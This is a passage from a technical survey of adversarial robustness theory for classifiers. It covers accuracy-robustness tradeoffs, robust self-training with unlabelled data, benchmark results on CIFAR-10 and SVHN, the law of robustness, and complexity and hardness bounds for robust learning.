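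They prove that within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most of order $\varepsilon$ if the boundary of the Bayes region is smooth, and of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it may have corners. Both bounds require the densities of the two classes to be continuous and their difference to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. An earlier result by two of the three gave a distance of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which in high dimensions hardly shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does.

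The accuracy lost to robustness can be small. In a one-dimensional example, the two classes are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1, and the negative class makes up 90% of the data. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 above a threshold of 1.10. An attacker with radius 0.1 effectively moves both centres 0.1 closer to zero, so the threshold that minimises robust error is 1.22. Switching to it raises the standard error from 7.01% to 7.06% and lowers the robust error from 7.84% to 7.79%. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is zero with or without the attacker, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy.

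Morris and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier conflicts between accuracy and robustness, which they attribute to overly simple sets of classifiers, as Nakkiran did before them. They describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier, so a richer set cannot remove that conflict. The two results are compatible because they concern different attack radii. For a fixed distribution, the new theorem describes how the accuracy loss falls as the radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks, whereas in the older model the attack is always large enough to reverse the weak features.

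The constants limit what the theorem can predict for images. With a smooth boundary, the constant typically grows in proportion to the dimension. At $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the product $d\varepsilon$ is about 96, while every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information unless the other factors are very small. The version for finite data needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. Even with $C=1.5$, this is about $10^{6900}$ examples for CIFAR-10. That version also assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the region that contains the data, whereas natural images probably fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

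### The property of the data that decides

Robustness does not have to reduce accuracy if the perturbation sets of differently labelled inputs never overlap. A classifier with zero standard error and zero robust error then exists, and any loss comes from limited data, the model or the training method. The alternating intervals show that it is not enough for the classes to be separate before perturbation.

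If the perturbed classes overlap, some robust error is unavoidable, but standard accuracy need not fall. Whether it does depends on whether the features that make the best standard classifier accurate remain useful after the perturbation. With two equally common normal classes on a line, the attacker makes the only feature less informative, but the most accurate standard classifier is also the most robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can reverse the features that raise standard accuracy above 95%.

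For standard image datasets, the measured distances indicate that overlap is at most rare at the usual perturbation radii, so a large unavoidable loss of accuracy is unlikely. The distances cannot rule out such a loss for the distribution that the images come from, and they don't apply to tasks with noisier labels or to larger perturbations.

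## Accuracy lost to robustness because data are limited

Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy when training data are limited, even if some classifier is both accurate and robust. Many functions fit a small training set, and adding perturbed copies of the examples can lead the learner to choose a worse one, even if every copy has the correct label.

### A correct example that makes predictions worse

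*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this effect with linear regression on three input values. For a numerical version, let the true value be $y=4x_1+4x_3$, without noise, and let the attacker add $(1,1,-1)$ to any input. This never changes the true value, because $4-4=0$, so the true weights $(4,0,4)$ have zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk, where risk is again the average squared error.

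The learner starts with one training example, the input $(0,0,1)$ with value 4. Infinitely many weight vectors fit it, and the learner chooses the shortest, $(0,0,4)$. When the perturbed copy $(1,1,0)$, also with value 4, is added, the shortest vector that fits both examples is $(2,2,4)$. The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 4, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 2.

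The damage depends on how large the inputs typically are in each coordinate. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the mean squares of the first two, a predictor with weights $(w_1,w_2,4)$ has standard risk

$$\lambda_1(4-w_1)^2+\lambda_2w_2^2 .$$

With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=5$, the added example raises the standard risk from 16 to 24. If the inputs are also normally distributed, it lowers the adversarial risk from about 38 to 24. The example then makes the fitted model more robust but less accurate, even though the true weights are perfect on both measures.

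For general true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, the added example raises the standard risk exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

In the numerical example, this means $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. If both true weights are positive and neither is more than three times the other, the example never reduces accuracy.

The same reasoning covers any number of dimensions and added points. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero here. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the added points determine and the original data did not, and let $u$ be the part that remains undetermined. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the added points reduce the standard risk by

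$$v^\top\Sigma v+2u^\top\Sigma v .$$

The first term is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. The second term can be negative, because errors in $v$ and $u$ may have partly cancelled before $v$ was learned. In the example, $v=(2,2,0)$ and $u=(2,-2,0)$, so the terms are 24 and −32, and the risk rises by 8.

In some cases the added points cannot increase the error. The second term is zero if inputs vary equally in every direction, because $u$ and $v$ are then perpendicular, or if the original and added points together determine all the weights, because $u$ is then zero. A single added point also cannot increase the error if it is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. For uncorrelated coordinates of different sizes, this means that the point lies along one coordinate axis.

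### The staircase example

Raghunathan and colleagues give a second example, in which a learner fits a curve. The true function is a staircase that rounds each input down to a whole number, and nearly all inputs are whole numbers. The learner picks the smoothest curve through its training points, meaning the cubic spline with the smallest total squared second derivative. Training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a straight line, which also matches the true function at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

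Suppose the curve must also stay level for a short distance to the right of each training point, as the staircase does. It is then flat just after 4, and its smoothest continuation stays at 4. At 9 it is wrong by 5, and its mean squared error over the points from 5 to 9 is 11, compared with zero for the straight line. The perturbed points lie on the staircase, but fitting them makes the curve miss the overall trend.

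When the upper steps in this problem are rare and the training set grows in proportion to the number of steps $s$, the ratio between the two standard risks grows at least in proportion to $s^2$. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a large rise in standard risk requires a complicated true function, one whose weights are sufficiently longer than those that standard training chooses.

The theorems concern linear models, including splines, which are linear in transformed inputs. For deep networks, the evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10, where the difference in error on unperturbed images between adversarial and standard training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy might vanish with unlimited data, but CIFAR-10 is too small to test that.

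### When more data widen the gap

More data do not always help, at least in simple models. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes with an ℓ∞ attacker. The learner minimizes the linear loss $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, which falls as the score for the correct class rises, while keeping each weight at or below $W$ in magnitude.

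In one dimension, let the class centres be $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and let $\bar z$ be the average of the training inputs after multiplying each by its label. Standard training maximizes $w\bar z$, so it sets the weight to $W$ or $-W$ according to the sign of $\bar z$. Robust training maximizes $w\bar z-\varepsilon|w|$. It makes the same choice if $|\bar z|>\varepsilon$, and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could more than cancel the feature.

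The table gives the average score for the correct class on unmodified test inputs when $\mu=1$, $W=1$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma=2$.

| Training examples | Standard training | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At $\varepsilon=0.5$, robust training improves with more data, but standard training at first improves faster. The gap between them grows from 0.01 to 0.11 at 16 examples and then shrinks to 0.02. Chen and colleagues prove that for $\varepsilon<\mu$ the gap keeps growing while

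$$n<\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2,$$

and that it shrinks steadily once $n$ is large enough. In this example, the gap is certain to grow up to 5 examples at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and up to 36 at $\varepsilon=0.99$. The growing phase has no upper limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$.

At $\varepsilon=1.5$, the attacker can reverse the feature, and the best robust weight is zero. With few examples, noise often pushes $\bar z$ above $\varepsilon$, so the learner uses the feature anyway and scores well on unmodified inputs. With more data, it drops the feature, and the gap grows with every increase in sample size.

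*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) reports three regimes for how the standard loss of the robust classifier itself changes with $n$ in the same Gaussian model.

| Attack radius | Further assumption | Standard loss as data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Below a fixed fraction of the smallest coordinate of the class centre | None | Falls throughout |
| Below the smallest coordinate, but above a larger fixed fraction of the largest | Same ratio μ/σ in every coordinate | Falls, rises, then falls again |
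| At least the largest coordinate | None | Rises after a possible initial fall |

The middle regime is doubtful because it does not follow from the stated training objective. For any $\varepsilon$ below $\mu$, more data make $\bar z$ more likely to be above $\varepsilon$ and less likely to be below $-\varepsilon$, so the average weight rises steadily and the loss never goes back up. The published curve would follow if training reversed the sign of the weight when $|\bar z|<\varepsilon$, but a weight of zero has a lower robust loss. The same discrepancy doubles the gap that Chen and colleagues report, without changing where it grows or shrinks.

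The linear loss also does not measure the number of errors. In one dimension, every positive weight gives the same classifications, so a smaller weight raises the loss without causing any errors. Min and colleagues therefore add a model whose loss is the number of misclassifications. The inputs lie in $N$ columns, each with a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$. The boundary is a step function that stays as close to height zero as the training data allow.

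Suppose $\varepsilon$ is above $2\mu$ but below half the distance between columns. To protect a positive training point, the boundary must drop to $\mu-\varepsilon$ in that column. This is below $-\mu$, so the negative point in the column is misclassified. In columns without training data, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both points correctly. With 100 columns, the expected standard error is 4.8% after 10 examples and 32% after 100, and it approaches 50% as the number of examples grows.

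In both models, more data does lasting harm only if the attacker is strong enough to cancel the difference between the classes. The conflict between accuracy and robustness then persists even with unlimited data, though a small sample hides it. The distances measured on CIFAR-10 suggest that the usual attack radius is well below this level, so these results do not contradict the shrinking gap that Raghunathan and colleagues observed.

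### Robust self-training

The extra data don't need labels, because a learner can penalize unstable answers without knowing the correct ones, as TRADES does. The learner still needs labels to determine which answer is correct, but a modest number is enough for good standard accuracy.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use this in a procedure called robust self-training.

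1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images, without any attack.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. Its answers are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network with a robust loss, such as that of TRADES, on both sets of images. A weight sets how much the unlabelled images count.

Carmon and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the additional samples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled. The learner needs only enough labels to train a classifier with a standard (non-robust) error of one third. This classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs. The learner then multiplies each input by its pseudo-label and averages the results to get a new weight vector. If a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the wrong ones cancel some of the right ones and shrink the signal in the average by a factor of $1-2e$. The noise stays about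 the same, so the learner needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many inputs, or 9 times as many at an error rate of one third. The shrinkage does no other harm, because only the direction of the weight vector affects the predictions.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues prove a similar result with a single label. In the earlier example with $d=10^8$, one labelled input gives nearly perfect pseudo-labels, so about 2,850 unlabelled inputs are enough for plain averaging to reach 1% robust error.

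### Why self-training can also restore standard accuracy

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher standard risk than the standard predictor that supplies the pseudo-labels. They also prove that the self-trained predictor's adversarial risk equals its standard risk. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, so that the learner knows the covariance $\Sigma$ exactly.

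In the three-dimensional example, self-training considers only weights that fit the labelled example and give the same prediction before and after the attack. These are the vectors $(w_1,w_2,4)$ with $w_1+w_2=4$. Adversarial training chose the shortest of them. Self-training instead chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the standard predictor $(0,0,4)$, so it minimizes

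$$\lambda_1w_1^2+\lambda_2w_2^2 .$$

With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=5$, the solution is $w_1=10/3$ and $w_2=2/3$. Both risks are about 2.7. They were 24 after training on the perturbed copy, and the standard risk was 16 before it. The unlabelled inputs show that the second coordinate is typically large, so an error in the second weight adds a lot to the risk.

The general proof is geometric. The true weights satisfy all the constraints, and self-training moves the standard predictor to the nearest point that also satisfies them. Distance here is the average squared difference between predictions, which is also how the standard risk measures error. Moving to the nearest point of a flat set cannot increase the distance to any point in that set, including the true weights.

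### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. To select them, they trained a network to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each of the ten classes and removed near-duplicates of test images. The network that supplied the pseudo-labels was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set.

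Raghunathan and colleagues later used the same images with two robust losses. The table shows robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
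| TRADES | 0 | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlabelled images raised both standard and robust accuracy for adversarial training and TRADES. But they also raised the accuracy of standard training, to 96.4%. Standard accuracy is still 4.6 points lower than this with adversarial training and 6.7 points lower with TRADES. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could close this gap.

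Some comparisons in the table involve networks from different research groups. For a more direct comparison, Carmon and colleagues trained the same network with TRADES on the labelled images alone and stopped when robust accuracy was highest. This network had 84.5% standard accuracy and 54.1% robust accuracy under a stronger, tuned PGD attack, compared with 89.7% and 62.5% for their self-trained network. About 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half of the gain from 500,000. Two popular ways of augmenting the labelled images, cutting out patches and combining automatically chosen transformations, gave essentially no improvement in robustness.

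These attacks predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be too high. However, at least part of the benefit of unlabelled images does not depend on the choice of attack. Carmon and colleagues also tested networks with certified robustness, where a statistical procedure guarantees, with high confidence, that no perturbation within a given radius changes the network's answer. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, unlabelled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

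Carmon and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled data directly on SVHN, which has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000. They trained on the core set alone, on both sets without the extra images' labels, and on both sets with all the labels.

| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Core set | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core set and unlabelled extra images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
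| Core set and labelled extra images | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the additional images, and their true labels added only 0.4 points.

Uesato and colleagues found much the same with far fewer labels. They trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and treated another 32,000 as unlabelled. Robust accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 32.5% from the labelled images alone and 55.5% when all the images had labels. On SVHN at a radius of 0.01, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images gave 84.4%, compared with 66.0% from the labelled images alone and 86.2% with all the labels. Their best method trains on fixed pseudo-labels and also penalises any change in the network's current prediction under attack.

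### Fewer labels for every distribution

Unlabelled data can also replace labels in robust PAC learning. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) study a learner given as many unlabelled examples as a supervised method would need labelled ones. They prove that this learner can need arbitrarily fewer labels than supervised robust learning, depending on the class of classifiers. The number of labels it needs is determined by a different complexity measure from the supervised one, with nearly matching upper and lower bounds.

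Ordinary PAC learning has no such gap between supervised and semi-supervised learning. The total number of examples does not fall, so the saving in labels matters only where unlabelled examples are easy to obtain. The theorem also does not cover pseudo-labels from an imperfect network or unlabelled data from a different distribution, both of which are common in practice.

### Wrong pseudo-labels and unsuitable images

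Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 by varying how many images they used to train the first network, which gave it error rates between 7% and 48%. The final network's robust accuracy hardly changed at error rates up to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than the best result without unlabelled data. Their explanation is that training on an image with the wrong label still helps keep the network's answer stable around that image.

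Standard accuracy is more sensitive to errors in the pseudo-labels. In a comparison without adversarial training, it fell by 0.78 points for each point of pseudo-label error. A trained network's mistakes follow a pattern that another network can learn, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. Self-training therefore cannot be expected to preserve high standard accuracy when the network that produced the pseudo-labels is inaccurate.

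Irrelevant images can do more damage. Carmon and colleagues analyse a Gaussian model in which only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs contains any signal. Self-training then needs, up to a constant factor, $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled inputs as it would if all were relevant. If half are relevant, it needs four times as many inputs, including twice as many relevant ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, self-training still improved robustness when only half of the unlabelled images were relevant.

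Uesato and colleagues found a case where adding training images made the network worse. They chose images by web search term and by how confidently a CIFAR-10 network classified them, then trained the same architecture on all of CIFAR-10 plus one of three selections of increasing size. They also found the MultiTargeted attack much stronger than 20-step PGD.

| Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 steps | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
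|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 images to a larger share of them falling outside the CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues used the same number of images from the same collection and still gained robustness, possibly because their selection network had an explicit class for irrelevant images. The two groups also used different training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

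With 200,000 unlabelled images, the gain over TRADES was 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.77 under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. Uesato and colleagues noticed that their smaller networks could no longer fit the larger training set under attack. A network about three times as deep raised the MultiTargeted result to 56.30%.

CIFAR-10 is a favourable test for self-training because its creators picked its images by hand from the same collection that supplied the unlabelled ones. Uesato and colleagues trained with only 4,000 labels and added 32,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy was 48.6% when the unlabelled images came from the wider collection, 5.5 points lower than when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Self-training would probably help less on a task without such a closely matched source of images.

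*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) keeps the same two-stage procedure, training a pseudo-labeller first and then training adversarially on both sets of images, but aims to use fewer unlabelled images. Each additional image adds computation to adversarial training, even if the image is free to obtain.

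## The model size and computation that robustness requires

More data cannot make a network robust if the network is too small to represent a robust classifier, or if finding one takes too much computation. Researchers have constructed distributions on which robust learning requires a far larger network than standard learning, and distributions on which it requires far more computation. A better-known theorem, the law of robustness, covers more realistic distributions, but it concerns how smoothly a model can fit its training data rather than how accurate the model is under attack.

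### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function $f$ is its maximum slope, the largest value of $|f(x)-f(x')|/\|x-x'\|_2$ over all pairs of inputs. An ℓ2 attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $L\varepsilon$, so a small $L$ guarantees a stable output.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant. Let the model have $p$ parameters and the training set $n$ examples with $d$ input dimensions. If the mean squared training error is below the noise level by at least $\eta$, then with high probability

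$$L\;\ge\;c\,\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for some constant $c$, up to logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are typically enough to fit $n$ labels if the slope does not matter. To keep the slope bounded as the dataset grows, the model needs about $nd$.

The theorem has three assumptions, which Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, set out before relaxing two of them. The labels, which lie between −1 and 1, must be partly unpredictable. The noise level is the average variance of the label given the input, $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)]$, and it must be positive. The model's output must also depend smoothly on its parameters, whose size may grow only polynomially. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$,

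$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

where $c$ is another constant. In words, a smooth function of many variables has almost the same value at nearly all inputs. Points drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 have this property, as do Gaussian inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify, so each class can have its own cluster.

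### Why smooth fitting takes d times as many parameters

The proof asks how likely it is that a smooth function matches random label noise by chance.

1. Write each label as its expected value plus noise $z_i$. The noise alone contributes about $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error. For the error to be $\eta$ lower, the function's outputs must correlate with the noise, so that the average of $z_i f(x_i)$ is at least about $\eta/2$.
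2. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its output typically differs from its mean by only about $L/\sqrt d$. The mean itself cannot help to match the noise, because positive and negative noise cancel out.
3. The average of $n$ such small random terms is of order $L/\sqrt{nd}$. The probability that it reaches $\eta/2$ is at most about $\exp(-nd\,\eta^2/L^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent.
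4. A model with $p$ parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a finite list of about $e^{p}$ functions approximates them all, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any function on the list matches the noise is therefore at most about $\exp(p-nd\,\eta^2/L^2)$.
5. This probability is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd\,\eta^2/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

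Without a limit on the slope, each term in step 3 could be of order 1 instead of $L/\sqrt d$. The factor $d$ would then disappear, leaving the usual requirement of about $n$ parameters.

Step 4 fails if the parameters can be arbitrarily large, because no list of manageable length then covers all the functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with unbounded weights and piecewise linear activation functions. A two-layer network with $m$ neurons has about $md$ parameters, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$ and smooth fitting requires about one neuron per training example.

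### The law applied to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images with $d=3{,}072$ values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The table shows how the bound falls as the number of parameters grows, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor $\eta$.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 154 million | 1 |

Two random inputs of length 1 are typically about 1.4 apart. A function with slope 55 can go from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.036, less than 3% of the typical distance between inputs. With slope 1, it would need a distance of 2.

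These numbers are not estimates of the network size that CIFAR-10 requires. The bound is proportional to $\eta$, which cannot exceed the noise level. If 1% of labels in a two-class problem were flipped at random, the noise level would be 0.04, and the 55 in the first row would fall to at most 2.2. Neighbouring pixels also have similar values, so images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If about 300 dimensions mattered, the model would need roughly 15 million parameters instead of 154 million.

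It is also not known whether the distribution of natural images satisfies isoperimetry. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that a weaker form of concentration gives the same rate under an extra condition on the model's capacity. Wu, Huang and Zhang drop the assumption for inputs in a bounded region, but their lower bound on $L$ is only of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and doubling it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. Without some assumption of this kind, the law barely constrains $L$ in high dimensions.

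### Smooth fitting and robust test error

The Lipschitz constant is a model's steepest slope anywhere, including where there are no data. Suppose one class lies below −1 on a line and the other above +1. A classifier that switches classes abruptly at zero has an infinite Lipschitz constant, but no attack with a radius below 1 can fool it. The law also doesn't apply to models that don't fit the label noise. The size it gives is necessary but not sufficient, since a network with more than $nd$ parameters may still have a large slope after training.

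*The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, whose outputs jump at the decision boundary. If a classifier with far fewer than $nd$ parameters fits the training data, either the score behind its decisions must be steep or its confidence must be low on average. The result still concerns the fit to the training data.

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust test error an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a first step with a simple inequality. Let $\hat R$ be the mean squared training error without an attack. An attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ can move each prediction by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$. On new data, no function can have an error below the noise level $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. The robust generalization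 gap, measured here in squared error, is therefore at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least $0.25-0.09=0.16$. With no attacker, the same formula gives a gap of at least 0.21. The inequality shows that fitting label noise produces a gap even when the function is smooth, but it does not show that robustness makes the gap larger.

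More and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to derive lower bounds on $L$. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is again of order $n^{1/d}$. For only those functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius. This second bound holds only if $\eta$ exceeds several error terms, one of which is a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 and $\eta$ is below 1, so the bound can apply only if that constant is less than about 1.

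Neither bound contains the number of parameters $p$. More and colleagues say that $p can enter only through further assumptions, such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments. It therefore remains open whether the law implies that small networks have high robust test error.

### Simple accurate classifiers and complex robust ones

Other theorems address robust test error directly. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two tasks on which a simple classifier can be accurate but only a complex one can be robust.

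The first is close to the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each coordinate matches the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51, and the attacker can change each coordinate by ½. A simple classifier here means a linear one, such as the sign of the sum of $k$ coordinates.

| Coordinates used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | practically 0% |

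Using more coordinates makes the sum more accurate, but it also gives the attacker more values to change. Rounding every coordinate before summing removes the perturbation, as in the binary model. A slightly more complex classifier therefore avoids the conflict between accuracy and robustness, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Nakkiran suggests that the conflict observed in practice may come from the limited classifiers in use rather than from the data.

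In the second task, this modest extra complexity is not enough. Each input contains a string $z$ of, say, 100 random bits, and its label is $g(z)$, where $g$ assigns 0 or 1 to every possible string at random. The input also has a coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, and a classifier that reads it makes no errors. But an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can erase this coordinate, and the classifier must then compute $g(z)$ from the bits.

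A robust classifier exists. It rounds the bits and looks up the answer in a table of $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) entries. For most choices of $g$, a program much shorter than this table can't do noticeably better than guessing. The robust classifier is therefore exponentially more complex than the accurate one.

Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. A milder version would use a function that is hard only for networks up to a certain size. He also describes a variant in which every coordinate has the same distribution, so the fragile information does not stand out in a single coordinate.

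*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network that minimizes the ordinary training loss tends to use simple features that fit the data easily, and can ignore the more complex features needed for robustness.

### Networks of exponential size

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how large a neural network must be to classify robustly. The network uses ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. They assume that the classes are well separated, as Yang and colleagues found in image datasets. The table gives their bounds on the number of parameters and an earlier result for ordinary fitting, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

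| Task | Sufficient size | Necessary size |
|---|---|---|
| Fit n training labels | √n | √n |
| Fit them under attack | nd | √(nd) |
| Low robust test error | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| The same, for data on a k-dimensional surface | exponential in k | exponential in k |

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt n$ is 224, $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 12,400 and $nd$ is 154 million. Ordinary networks can therefore fit the training set robustly. Low robust test error also requires the network to classify correctly around inputs outside the training set.

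The exponential lower bound in $d$ holds even when a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. For example, a 20-dimensional cube has $2^{20}$ corners, about a million. Suppose each corner has an arbitrary label, and a 21st coordinate is slightly positive for one label and slightly negative for the other. A linear classifier can separate the classes using only that coordinate. If an attacker erases it, a robust classifier has to represent the labels of all the corners, and each further dimension doubles their number.

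A model whose VC dimension is far below a million cannot represent most of these labellings, even approximately. The VC dimension of an ordinary network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so that number must grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. The attack radius can be arbitrarily small, because the label coordinate can be even smaller.

Real data may vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. For example, photographs of one object under changing light and camera angle have only a few degrees of freedom. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension $k$, a network of size exponential in $k$ is enough for robustness, and that some such data require exponential size.

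Li and colleagues conjecture that the large robust test error of trained networks comes from this limit on what practical networks can represent rather than from poor algorithms. Their theorems do not establish this for images. The lower bounds concern the worst pair of separated classes. In the cube, the labels follow no pattern, so no learner could predict the labels of unseen corners under attack. Image classes such as cats and dogs are presumably easier to tell apart. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, which fits the conjecture, but this doesn't show whether the required size is exponential.

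### Robust learning that takes too long

Even when a small robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, finding it may take too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that if the learner knows that one of $M$ candidate classifiers is robust, RERM needs a number of examples proportional to $\log M$. With $2^d$ candidates, this is on the order of $d$ examples, but comparing the candidates one by one takes $2^d$ steps.

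They then construct a task for which faster methods also seem to fail. The two classes differ only within a hidden subspace spanned by a few directions, and in all other directions the inputs are standard normal noise. Along each hidden direction, each class clusters around its own set of values, and the two sets interleave, but both distributions have the same mean, variance and many higher moments as a standard normal.

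A learner who knew the subspace could separate the classes by a wide margin. Otherwise, the learner has to find the subspace among exponentially many candidates, and simple averages over the data give almost no information about which one is correct.

As described so far, the task is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn make standard learning easy by adding one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small positive number for the other. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is quick to train. If an attacker can erase the coordinate, the learner has to solve the original problem.

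Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove the hardness in the statistical query model, where a learner chooses functions and receives their averages over the data, each with a small error, but no individual examples. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent fit this model, but nearest-neighbour methods do not. Robust learning in this model takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. They believe that the task is hard for all algorithms, but they do not prove it.

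### Hardness from cryptography

A second construction covers every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on a cryptographic assumption. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), one class consists of random bit strings and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string. This generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo $N$, the product of two large primes, and records whether each root is odd or even.

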